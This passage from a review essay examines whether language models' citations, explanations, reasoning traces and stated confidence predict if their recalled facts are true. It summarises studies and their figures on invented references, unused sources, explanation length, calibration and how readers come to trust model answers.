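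These results come from an outdated model and a specialised subject. Fan and colleagues provide evidence from newer models, though they measured whether the source supports the claim rather than whether the claim is true. They asked models for inline citations, then used another model with access to the full text of the sources to check whether each reference was correct and whether its content supported the claim. They counted a claim as hallucinated if it failed either check.

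We can also use these rates to calculate how often a correct reference didn't support its claim. On research questions, for example, 28.1% of GPT-5.2's claims failed the reference check, 73.8% failed the content check, and 75.3% failed at least one, so 26.6% failed both (28.1 + 73.8 − 75.3). That means 47.2% failed only the content check (73.8 − 26.6). Since 71.9% of claims had a correct reference, the reference didn't support the claim in about two-thirds of those cases.

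| | Reference failed | Content failed | Content failed, among correct references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, from memory | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

When these models worked from memory, a correct reference usually did not support the claim beside it. Many of the unsupported claims may still be true, because another source could support them. The automatic judge also makes mistakes, and its results on the content check matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time.

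Fan and colleagues suggest that models do better on references because paper titles recur all over the web, while the finer points of a paper often appear only in its full text. For a specialised finding, a model may therefore recall the paper's title but not what the paper found, so a correct title is weak evidence for the claim. The opposite can happen with a popular fact. Many more documents probably mention that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk than mention any particular book about the club, so a model could get the fact right and still invent a book as its source. The invented book would then be weak evidence against the answer.

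This makes it risky to use a source's existence as a general test of whether a claim is true. Shared memory could still link the source's existence to the claim's accuracy, but the strength of that link would depend on whether the fact or the source is better known. None of these studies compared right and wrong answers to the same question, or answers with equal confidence, so the link in Zuccon and colleagues' data could also come entirely from easier questions having sources that are easier to recall.

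### Real sources that the model did not use

A cited document can be real and relevant and still have played no part in the answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas and colleagues altered the retrieved passages to identify answers that came from memory, and most of those answers still carried a citation. Larger models relied on memory more often. In one family of models, the share of testable claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. When the 7-billion-parameter model could produce the fact without any passages, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% when it could not.

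A reliable passage can help confirm that a claim is true even if the model did not get the claim from it, although Abbas and colleagues argue that it cannot. If such a passage gives Berlin as Germany's capital, it supports the answer "Berlin" however the model arrived at it. An answer from memory that agrees with the passage may even be better supported than one copied from it, because two partly separate sources then agree. A misleading citation to a passage the model did not use matters more to someone who wants to know what the model relied on, or who sees the name of the source but never opens it.

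In the experiment, the answers from memory were probably correct, because they kept the original fact that the passages had stated before the researchers changed it. Anyone who opened the cited passage would have found that it contradicted the answer and might have rejected a true claim. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model gave a more helpful response that included both the altered fact and the original one and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

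Abbas and colleagues used a standard automatic check that estimates whether a passage supports a claim, but its scores were no better than chance at distinguishing answers from memory from answers based on the passages. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That would defeat any check of support in ordinary use, but it doesn't fully explain this result, because the altered passages no longer contained the original fact. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the cited passage contained the stated value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. Searching the passage for the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the program was evidently poor at noticing a changed number.

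Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed fact with and without the passages gave the best signal, with an average AUROC of 0.79. Much of that signal reflected whether the model already knew the fact. Among facts the 7-billion-parameter model could produce unaided, the AUROC fell to 0.65. Because answers from memory were uncommon, more than half of the claims the method flagged had in fact come from the passages.

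## Whether a fuller explanation signals a truer answer

Most models explain their factual answers, even when they cite no sources. A fuller explanation usually looks more convincing, but whether the answer is more likely to be true depends on what makes the explanation fuller, which could be more words, more names and dates, tighter logic, or more facts that hold up when checked.

### Explanations in a quiz tournament

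*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations in a quiz competition that teamed 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI agents. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and written explanations, and could then change its own. On one question, the correct answer was nitrogen, the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent reasoned soundly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another answered nitrogen with 87% confidence.

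The researchers extracted 57 features from each explanation. Programs computed 49 of them, such as the number of words, the share of hedging words and the overlap with the question's wording. GPT-4o rated the other eight on a five-point scale. Those eight included whether the explanation showed understanding of the question, whether it cited specific clues as evidence, and whether its logic led from the clues to the answer. The researchers then tested how well each feature, used alone, separated right answers from wrong ones.

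GPT-4o's ratings did best, correctly classifying 76% of the answers when based on question understanding, 74% when based on either evidence grounding or displays of subject knowledge, and 72% when based on coherence. But a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time, so calling every answer right would classify about 59% correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, using the question-understanding rating instead would reduce errors from 406 to 240.

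That is a real improvement, but accuracy alone does not determine how well the feature separates right answers from wrong ones. If the feature correctly classified 76% of the right answers and 76% of the wrong ones, its AUROC as a yes-or-no signal would be 0.76. With 90% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones classified correctly, its overall accuracy would be the same, but its AUROC would be 0.73.

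The human players relied on different features. When they chose between two agents' explanations, the presence of quotation marks predicted their choice 70% of the time, similarity in meaning to the question 66%, and words shared with the question 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing. All three features only weakly predicted whether the answer was right. GPT-4o's ratings mostly predicted the players' choices poorly, except for evidence grounding, which helped predict both choices and accuracy. In one round, a player trusted an agent's "citation" because it came from the text of the question, and the team switched to that agent's correct answer.

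The high scores for GPT-4o's ratings may not reflect the explanations themselves. GPT-4o knows a lot of trivia, and several of the agents ran on it. If it recognised that nitrogen was the right answer, it may have rated the explanation for carbon low for that reason. Its ratings would then partly measure its opinion of the answer, which a reader could get by asking GPT-4o the question. A better test would compare its ratings with its direct verdict on each answer, to see whether the explanation added anything.

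"Evidence" also had a narrow meaning in this study. Quiz questions are full of clues, and an explanation scored well if it cited specific ones. A question about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk has almost none, so a model would have to supply the evidence from memory. The tournament therefore provides little information about remembered sources.

The analysis also combined agents whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so a feature of an explanation could predict accuracy just by showing which agent wrote it. One agent used a separate model to write its explanations, so their style may not reflect how the agent reached its answers.

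### Length

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found this pattern, and also found that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern on reasoning problems in nearly every model it tested. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. Length predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782.

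Part of the link between length and error is arithmetic, because a longer text makes more claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, five claims will all be true 77% of the time, but twenty only 36%. So if one false claim is enough to count an output as hallucinated, longer outputs will be counted as hallucinated more often, even if the model is equally reliable at every length. When *HalluCXR* looked only at narrow questions with short answers, which are closer to questions about a single recalled fact, the AUROC for length fell to 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

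Reliability can also fall as a model writes more. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) asked a model for biographies of different lengths and found that about 94.5% of statements were true at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500. If the longest biographies included roughly the same material as the shortest, the extra 400 words were about 89.5% accurate. The model may have started with the facts it recalls most reliably, which would explain the drop. The decline was smaller when the model described facts instead of people, from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

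Comparing different models can reverse the pattern. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tested agents that research legal questions and found that models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of about 0.7). This seems to be because more capable models often wrote more, not because length helped. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers at about 2,320 words.

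A reader therefore can't interpret length without knowing what is normal for the model and the type of question. These studies also measured the length of whole answers, not of explanations attached to short answers. Gor and colleagues measured the length of explanations and concluded that longer ones are not necessarily better.

### Specificity, coherence and truth

A specific explanation contains precise details such as names, dates and figures. People's recall was more accurate when they gave specific reasons, but there is little direct evidence about models. The closest measure in the quiz study is GPT-4o's rating of displayed subject knowledge, which has the same weakness as its other ratings. Models can also easily invent precise details, as ChatGPT did when it fabricated references. Specificity may therefore be a weak signal until someone checks the details.

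Coherence is easier to judge without outside information, because a reader can notice when an explanation contradicts itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) wrote 12 difficult questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and asked ChatGPT in separate chats why each answer was correct. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, but none of the explanations for right answers did. One of the three included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

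As a yes-or-no signal, consistency has an AUROC of 0.625 in these 24 explanations. The sample is so small that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. A contradiction would still be a good reason to doubt an answer. Its absence is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, with a likelihood ratio of 1.00 / 0.75 = 1.33, because nine of the 12 wrong answers also had consistent explanations.

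The strongest evidence comes from a study that checked the details in a model's reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-2.5-Flash answer 2,000 factual questions 100 times each, without search. Before each answer, the model wrote out its reasoning in a trace, as many current models do. The researchers extracted the factual claims from each trace, removed any that only repeated the question or gave away the answer, and used the same model with web search to check the rest. They counted a trace as clean if all its claims were true and as hallucinated if any were false.

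| | Right after a clean trace | Right after a hallucinated trace | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% | 2.0 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% | 5.2 |

SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and EntityQuestions consists of questions built from simple templates. On both, answers are much less accurate after traces with false facts than after clean traces, but hard questions could produce both the false facts and the wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question. They plotted accuracy after traces with false facts against accuracy after clean ones and fitted a line. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, and they interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts are associated with wrong answers even when the question is the same.

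The slopes are weaker evidence than they may seem. Some questions had as few as ten clean traces, so their measured accuracy was imprecise, and imprecision on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even if there is no real difference. A simulation provides separate support. The researchers estimated how accurate the model would be if a user could keep only its better traces:

| | All traces | Traces that recall facts | Traces that recall only true facts |
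|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 27.9% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| EntityQuestions | 56.9% | 58.4% | 59.8% |

These gains are fairly small, and about half or more of each came from keeping only traces that recalled any facts at all. Checking whether those facts were true added another 1.1 points on one set and 1.4 on the other. True details seem to predict a correct answer somewhat, but much less than the pooled gap suggests.

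The shared-memory view predicts this link, but the model wrote these facts before it answered, so a false fact may have led it to a wrong answer. In that case, the link would not show that both came from the same weak memory.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

Because a model builds on what it has already written, its stated reasons can change the answer only if it writes them first. Any it adds afterwards can only justify the answer it has already given.

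In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash had to name the 10th king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. They then turned reasoning off again and gave the model the facts from its reasoning trace, without the statement that Birendra was the 10th king. It still answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Recalling the earlier kings evidently helped it recall the next one.

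The content of the reasoning isn't always what helps, however. The researchers replaced the model's traces with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it matched the length of the original. The share of questions it got right on a single attempt was:

| | No reasoning | Repeated filler | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

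Filler produced most of the improvement on both sets. Writing the phrase only once helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra text for more computation. More filler eventually stopped helping, and performance on SimpleQA-Verified declined beyond about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Real reasoning had a clearer advantage when the researchers gave the model many attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. They conclude that recalled facts account for most of the benefit by that measure. Even so, a sensible chain of facts that appears before a right answer may not have produced it.

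Reasoning seems mainly to help a model find facts it has already stored. Calderon and colleagues tested facts that models could not recall directly. In models trained to reason, thinking first recovered 40–65% of the facts stored in the weights, but at most about 20% of those that were not. It also helped more with obscure facts, which narrowed but did not close the gap in recall between rare and popular ones. Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

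An explanation that comes after the answer can't help the model recall the fact, but it can still be persuasive. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people used a seven-point scale to rate how well each ChatGPT response justified its answer. Responses with explanations but no sources averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend, which is a harsher test than asking it to explain an answer it chose itself. A model may give weaker explanations for wrong answers it chose itself, but these ratings show that a wrong answer can seem as well justified as a right one.

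An explanation written after the answer can still help a reader judge whether the answer is true, because defending a false answer may require false facts or lead to a contradiction, and the reader can check for both. The order on the screen may also differ from the order in which the model worked, since many current models reason out of sight and then present the answer first. The explanation below the answer may repeat facts that helped the model recall it, or it may be a new defence. None of these experiments compared how well reasons given before and after the answer predict the accuracy of the same recalled facts.

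Older work looked at the effect of short phrases such as "Wikipedia says". *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) sorted expressions of certainty and uncertainty into types, including mentions of sources, and studied how they affected models' answers to questions. It doesn't show whether an answer is more likely to be right when a model writes "Wikipedia says" on its own.

### How readers respond to explanations and citations

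Readers can trust a model's reasons too much, unlike the people who distrusted witnesses for mentioning a visible feature. Kim and colleagues showed 308 people responses from an imaginary model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each person answered eight questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it linked to sources.

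| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when its explanation was consistent (83.3%).

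The best combination depends on how accurate the model is. If people responded the same way to a better model, they would be most accurate when given both an explanation and sources once the model was right more than about 57% of the time, because the extra right answers they accepted would outnumber the extra wrong ones. People might trust a better model more, though, so this is only a rough estimate.

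The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and the researchers attached them to both right and wrong answers. Readers therefore couldn't judge an answer by whether it had sources and had to use what the sources said, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources but didn't click. Some of that difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

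Sources also made wrong answers more convincing in some ways. Among wrong answers without explanations, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of Theta's justification from 2.81 to 3.90. Invented or irrelevant sources could have the same effect without giving readers a way to discover the mistake.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how irrelevant sources affect trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one or five. Some people got links from searches related to the answer, and others got links picked at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation accounted for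 most of the increase.

In Ding and colleagues' statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but 0.13 is small given the uncertainty in the estimates. People checked the citations for only about 10% of the answers that had any, where checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address. The study didn't measure whether the answers were right, so it can't show how often people were wrong to trust them.

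Longer explanations have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that models' answers were right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. Each model answered first, then explained its answer in response to a second prompt. People who read the models' usual explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence scores on the same questions.

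A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a level of certainty, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with statements of certainty alone.

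These readers found little useful information in the explanations, but most of them lacked expert knowledge of the subjects and may have missed some. In the multiple-choice experiments, when they rejected a model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Someone who could check the claims in an explanation might have done better.

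The researchers assigned the levels of certainty in the second experiment regardless of whether the model was sure. They then simulated a more informative system by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy.

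## Whether stated reasons add to what confidence scores show

A developer can estimate whether a recalled fact is accurate without checking a citation, by looking up the probability the model gave its answer, asking the model how sure it is, or examining its internal activity. These signals are easier to collect than stated reasons, so the reasons need to add information about accuracy that the scores don't provide.

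### Three rival predictors

A language model writes one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum

log P(answer) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

If a model writes "Oasis" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.98, the answer has a probability of 0.69 and a log-probability of −0.38. Longer answers get lower totals, so researchers often average the log-probability per token. The score measures how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely they are to be true. A model that is equally likely to write "Oasis" or "The band Oasis" splits the probability between them, so each gets a lower score even if the model would never name another band. A falsehood that many documents repeat can have a very high probability.

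Any model that can answer a question can also give a verbal confidence score, even if its developers hide the token probabilities. The main weakness of these scores is that many models give almost the same number every time. A probe can also predict whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, but training one requires access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

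Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared verbal confidence, token probabilities and probes on 1,000 trivia questions that Gemma 3 4B, a small model, answered in its own words. Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, and 97.7% of the ratings were at the top of the scale. A score based on how spread out the model's probabilities were for the first token of the answer reached 0.701. Probes of the model's activations ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token. So the activations contained a good deal of information about accuracy that the model's stated confidence did not.

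Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten attempts, but that score counts how many of the ten were correct. Computing it requires the answer key, so it isn't an alternative to the other scores. It does show how stable the model's errors were. On a separate set of 2,000 questions, the model was right all ten times on 48% and wrong all ten times on 36%.

### Confidence as willingness to stand by an answer

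*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether verbal confidence is an estimate of accuracy. The model first answered a question. In a separate request, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be right, either by choosing one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or by giving a number from 0 to 100. In a third request, it chose either to abstain or to commit to the answer, which would then go to an imaginary user. The first two requests did not mention this choice.

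Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. One was a version of SimpleQA with four options per question, and the other was a set of science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro with ten. Kumaran calculated log-probability confidence from the probabilities of the option labels, rescaled to correct for overconfidence by an amount chosen using separate questions. For example, if the chosen option's log-probability is 8 higher than that of each of three others, its probability is 99.9%. Dividing the log-probabilities by 4 before converting them to probabilities lowers this to 71%.

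Across the eight combinations of model and question set, log-probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. Verbal confidence managed 0.53 to 0.65 with labels and roughly 0.5 to 0.68 with numbers. But verbal confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would commit. The results for SimpleQA, using the ten labels, were:

| | Labels: correct? | Labels: commits? | Log-probability: correct? | Log-probability: commits? |
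|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects readiness to stand by an answer, while log-probabilities reflect the evidence for it. The contrast is less clear on these factual questions than overall. For Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, log-probabilities also predicted commitment better than correctness, by 0.14 and 0.10. In the other six combinations, that gap was at most 0.05.

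A gap like this could arise even if verbal confidence were purely an estimate of accuracy. If a model commits whenever its confidence is at least 70%, for example, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly but predicts correctness only as well as the estimate allows. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that log-probabilities could explain and tested the remainder. With the ten labels, the remainder predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In some combinations, answers with a higher remainder were less likely to be right, which Kumaran takes as strong evidence that the remainder isn't extra information about accuracy.

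That reversal is probably at least partly an artefact. When a model gives many answers the same rating, subtracting the part explained by log-probability ranks those answers in reverse order of log-probability. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 rated 98.6% of its MMLU-Pro answers at 100. Its log-probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.80, and the remainder of its numerical confidence had an AUROC of 0.215, close to the 0.20 that an exact reversal would give. The same effect could hide a small amount of real information in the other results.

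A regression that includes all the scores at once avoids this problem, and the verbal measures also added little there. They contributed a median of about 2% of the variation in correctness that the scores explained together, compared with 42–87% for log-probabilities. On SimpleQA, neither verbal measure contributed more than 4.3% for any model.

Probes gave similar results. Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before it saw the request to commit or abstain. A probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66, about the same as the three confidence scores combined. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Shifting the model's activations along a direction specific to verbal confidence changed how often it abstained, so the link to the decision appears to be causal.

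GPT-4o's decision to commit to an answer or abstain was a modest guide to accuracy. On SimpleQA, it committed to 34.9% of its right answers and 15.4% of its wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3 and an AUROC of 0.60. The decision was also easy to change. Removing the standard prompt's warning that it was better to be safe than sorry lowered the abstention rate from 72% to 35%.

Kumaran did not test stated reasons, but the finding suggests that a phrase such as "I distinctly recall this" might be another expression of a model's readiness to stand by an answer. If so, someone who already had the log-probability would learn almost nothing about accuracy from the phrase.

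### Answers in the model's own words

All the log-probability results for these four models come from multiple-choice questions. This format favours log-probabilities because the probability of an option label doesn't depend on how the model would phrase the answer. It also removes part of the task that matters for parametric memory, since a model that picks from four bands doesn't have to recall the name Oasis.

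Kumaran also tested four models that reason before answering. Log-probabilities were available for two of them, in seven combinations of model and question set. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven. Log-probabilities did better for Gemini 3 Flash on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, and slightly better for Qwen on SimpleQA (0.56 against 0.54). Only one of the seven combinations had free-form answers, Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Verbal confidence scored 0.62 there and log-probabilities 0.55. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the probability of the final tokens reflects little of its earlier uncertainty.

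In an earlier study of free-form trivia answers, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.75 for average log-probability. They mainly wanted to know what produces the verbal rating. Six log-probability measures together explained 10% of the variation in it, while the model's activations just after the answer explained 38%.

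They then copied the activations that followed a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying activations between two high-confidence answers had much less effect. The model appears to form an assessment while it produces the answer and retrieve it when someone asks for a rating.

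Kumaran and colleagues conclude that verbal confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer than a simple readout of fluency. This is consistent with the later finding about commitment, because an evaluation can draw on much more than log-probabilities without the extra information bearing on whether the answer is true. Still, the free-form figures leave more room for verbal confidence to improve on log-probability, since the two scores correlate at only about 0.3. If both follow bell curves, combining them would give an AUROC of roughly 0.79, compared with 0.75 for log-probability alone.

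Log-probabilities can also predict accuracy poorly when models answer freely. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the average log-probability per token differed by only about 0.05 between right and wrong answers, so the tokens in right answers were about 5% more probable. The two distributions overlapped heavily. It would be easier for a stated reason to add information to a score that weak.

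A judgment that a model makes after answering may contain extra information. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right cure before they could name it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to name the cure declined faster than their ability to recognise it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with stock prices and basketball scores.

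A model could therefore give a wrong answer from a weak memory and still recognize that it was wrong. This would fail in one case from the same study, where researchers replaced a fact with a new version and models then gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct.

### Why the stated number varies so much

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for verbal confidence. On 100 trivia questions, two models' stated confidence predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. But the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively, so one more wrong answer with very high confidence would have lowered the first model's AUROC to about 0.86.

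Agreement with three further attempts scored only 0.765 and 0.790 on the same questions, because four of the nine errors in the first case and two of the eight in the second were repeated in every attempt. Asking again for confidence in the same answer, with an equivalent prompt, changed the rating by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

Newer models' confidence scores don't always predict accuracy better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked frontier models to judge which of several texts a teenager had written. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. The task requires judgment rather than recall, so these figures are weak evidence about factual memory. Pooling ratings across models can also mislead. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 between models,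 so a rating predicted which model had given it better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Part of the problem may arise when the model turns its internal state into a confidence score. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. They took prompts where a model was confident in a false answer and replaced that answer with the true one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Using cases where this lowered the model's confidence, they traced which components accounted for the difference.

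Fewer than 1% of the connections between components accounted for most of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74–79% of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, adjusting the ten most important components cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other.

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, since lowering every rating can also close the gap. For the second model, the best-calibrated setting had the smallest gap (0.018) and a Brier score of 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Another setting had a larger gap (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), which implies that it separated right and wrong answers better.

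In a preregistered experiment, Cacioli tried to train a model to state confidence that better matched its internal information. The training examples paired answers with ratings based on how often the model got each question right in ten attempts. The plan included only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly every example had a high rating. After training, verbal AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the share of correct answers fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

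An unplanned second attempt included the questions the model got wrong, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%, and answers with those ratings were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. Training with shuffled ratings produced no gain. But there was no reliable improvement among questions of similar difficulty, so the model may have learned mainly to recognise hard questions.

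### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Models that reason at length before answering may be better at judging how likely their answers are to be right, since they have time to notice doubts. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, including all 12 on factual questions. The published figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every dataset, which is probably a copying error. For the other four, AUROC on the factual questions was 0.01 to 0.10 higher than for their counterparts.

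These gains did not depend on more accurate answers. On one factual set, GLM-Z1 was right less often than its counterpart (57% against 64%), but its confidence had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). Confidence became more accurate as the reasoning went on. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed passages in which the model considered alternatives or revisited earlier steps.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, got less encouraging results on SimpleQA and FreshQA, a set of questions that includes recent events. The figures for SimpleQA were:

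| | Gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.324 | 0.705 |

The smaller reasoning models were worse calibrated and the large one was better calibrated, but AUROC hardly changed for any of them. On FreshQA, AUROC rose by about 0.03 to 0.04 in all three pairs.

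Differences in question difficulty probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Yoon and colleagues' models got about 70–80% of the easier factual set right, whereas the smaller models in this table got only 5–7% of SimpleQA right. Reasoning can help a model weigh an answer against alternatives, but it helps less when the model recalls almost nothing. The reasoning models also declined far fewer questions. At the 32-billion-parameter size, they gave 76 "I don't know" responses across both sets, compared with 2,492 from the others. Calibration counted only the questions that a model attempted, so the reasoning models rated answers to many questions that the others had skipped.

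### Telling its own words from the user's

People also use confidence to judge where a memory came from, and Ranjan and colleagues tested whether this works for models. After a whole block of word pairs, their six models did little better than chance at saying which words they had made up and which they had copied from the user.

They also rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 6. In the delayed test, average confidence differed by only 0.001 points between right and wrong judgments. Confidence varied far more by model than by correctness.

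Telling the models after each judgment whether they had been correct affected them differently. Gemma 3 12B began to reverse its answers, attributing its own words to the user and the user's words to itself more often than not. Llama 3.3 70B, which had been good at the task without feedback, improved further, but the AUROC of its confidence fell to 0.34, meaning that it was usually more confident when wrong. That figure combines two kinds of word that received different levels of confidence. For the user's words alone, Llama's confidence became a better guide to its accuracy, so an overall AUROC can hide an improvement as well as exaggerate one.

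Remembering who supplied a word in a conversation differs from knowing where a fact learned in training came from. The conversation is still in the model's input, with each turn labelled as the user's or the model's, so the evidence is there for the model to find. The model has no such record of its training, and a well-known fact may have no single correct source.

The word task also doesn't measure anything like a fact's accuracy. A model can be right or wrong about who supplied "pillow", but the word itself is neither true nor false. Neither failure nor success on the task would show whether a model has learned links between facts and documents. The results are better evidence about a narrower danger, that a model in a long conversation will treat its own earlier mistake as something the user said.

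### The missing test

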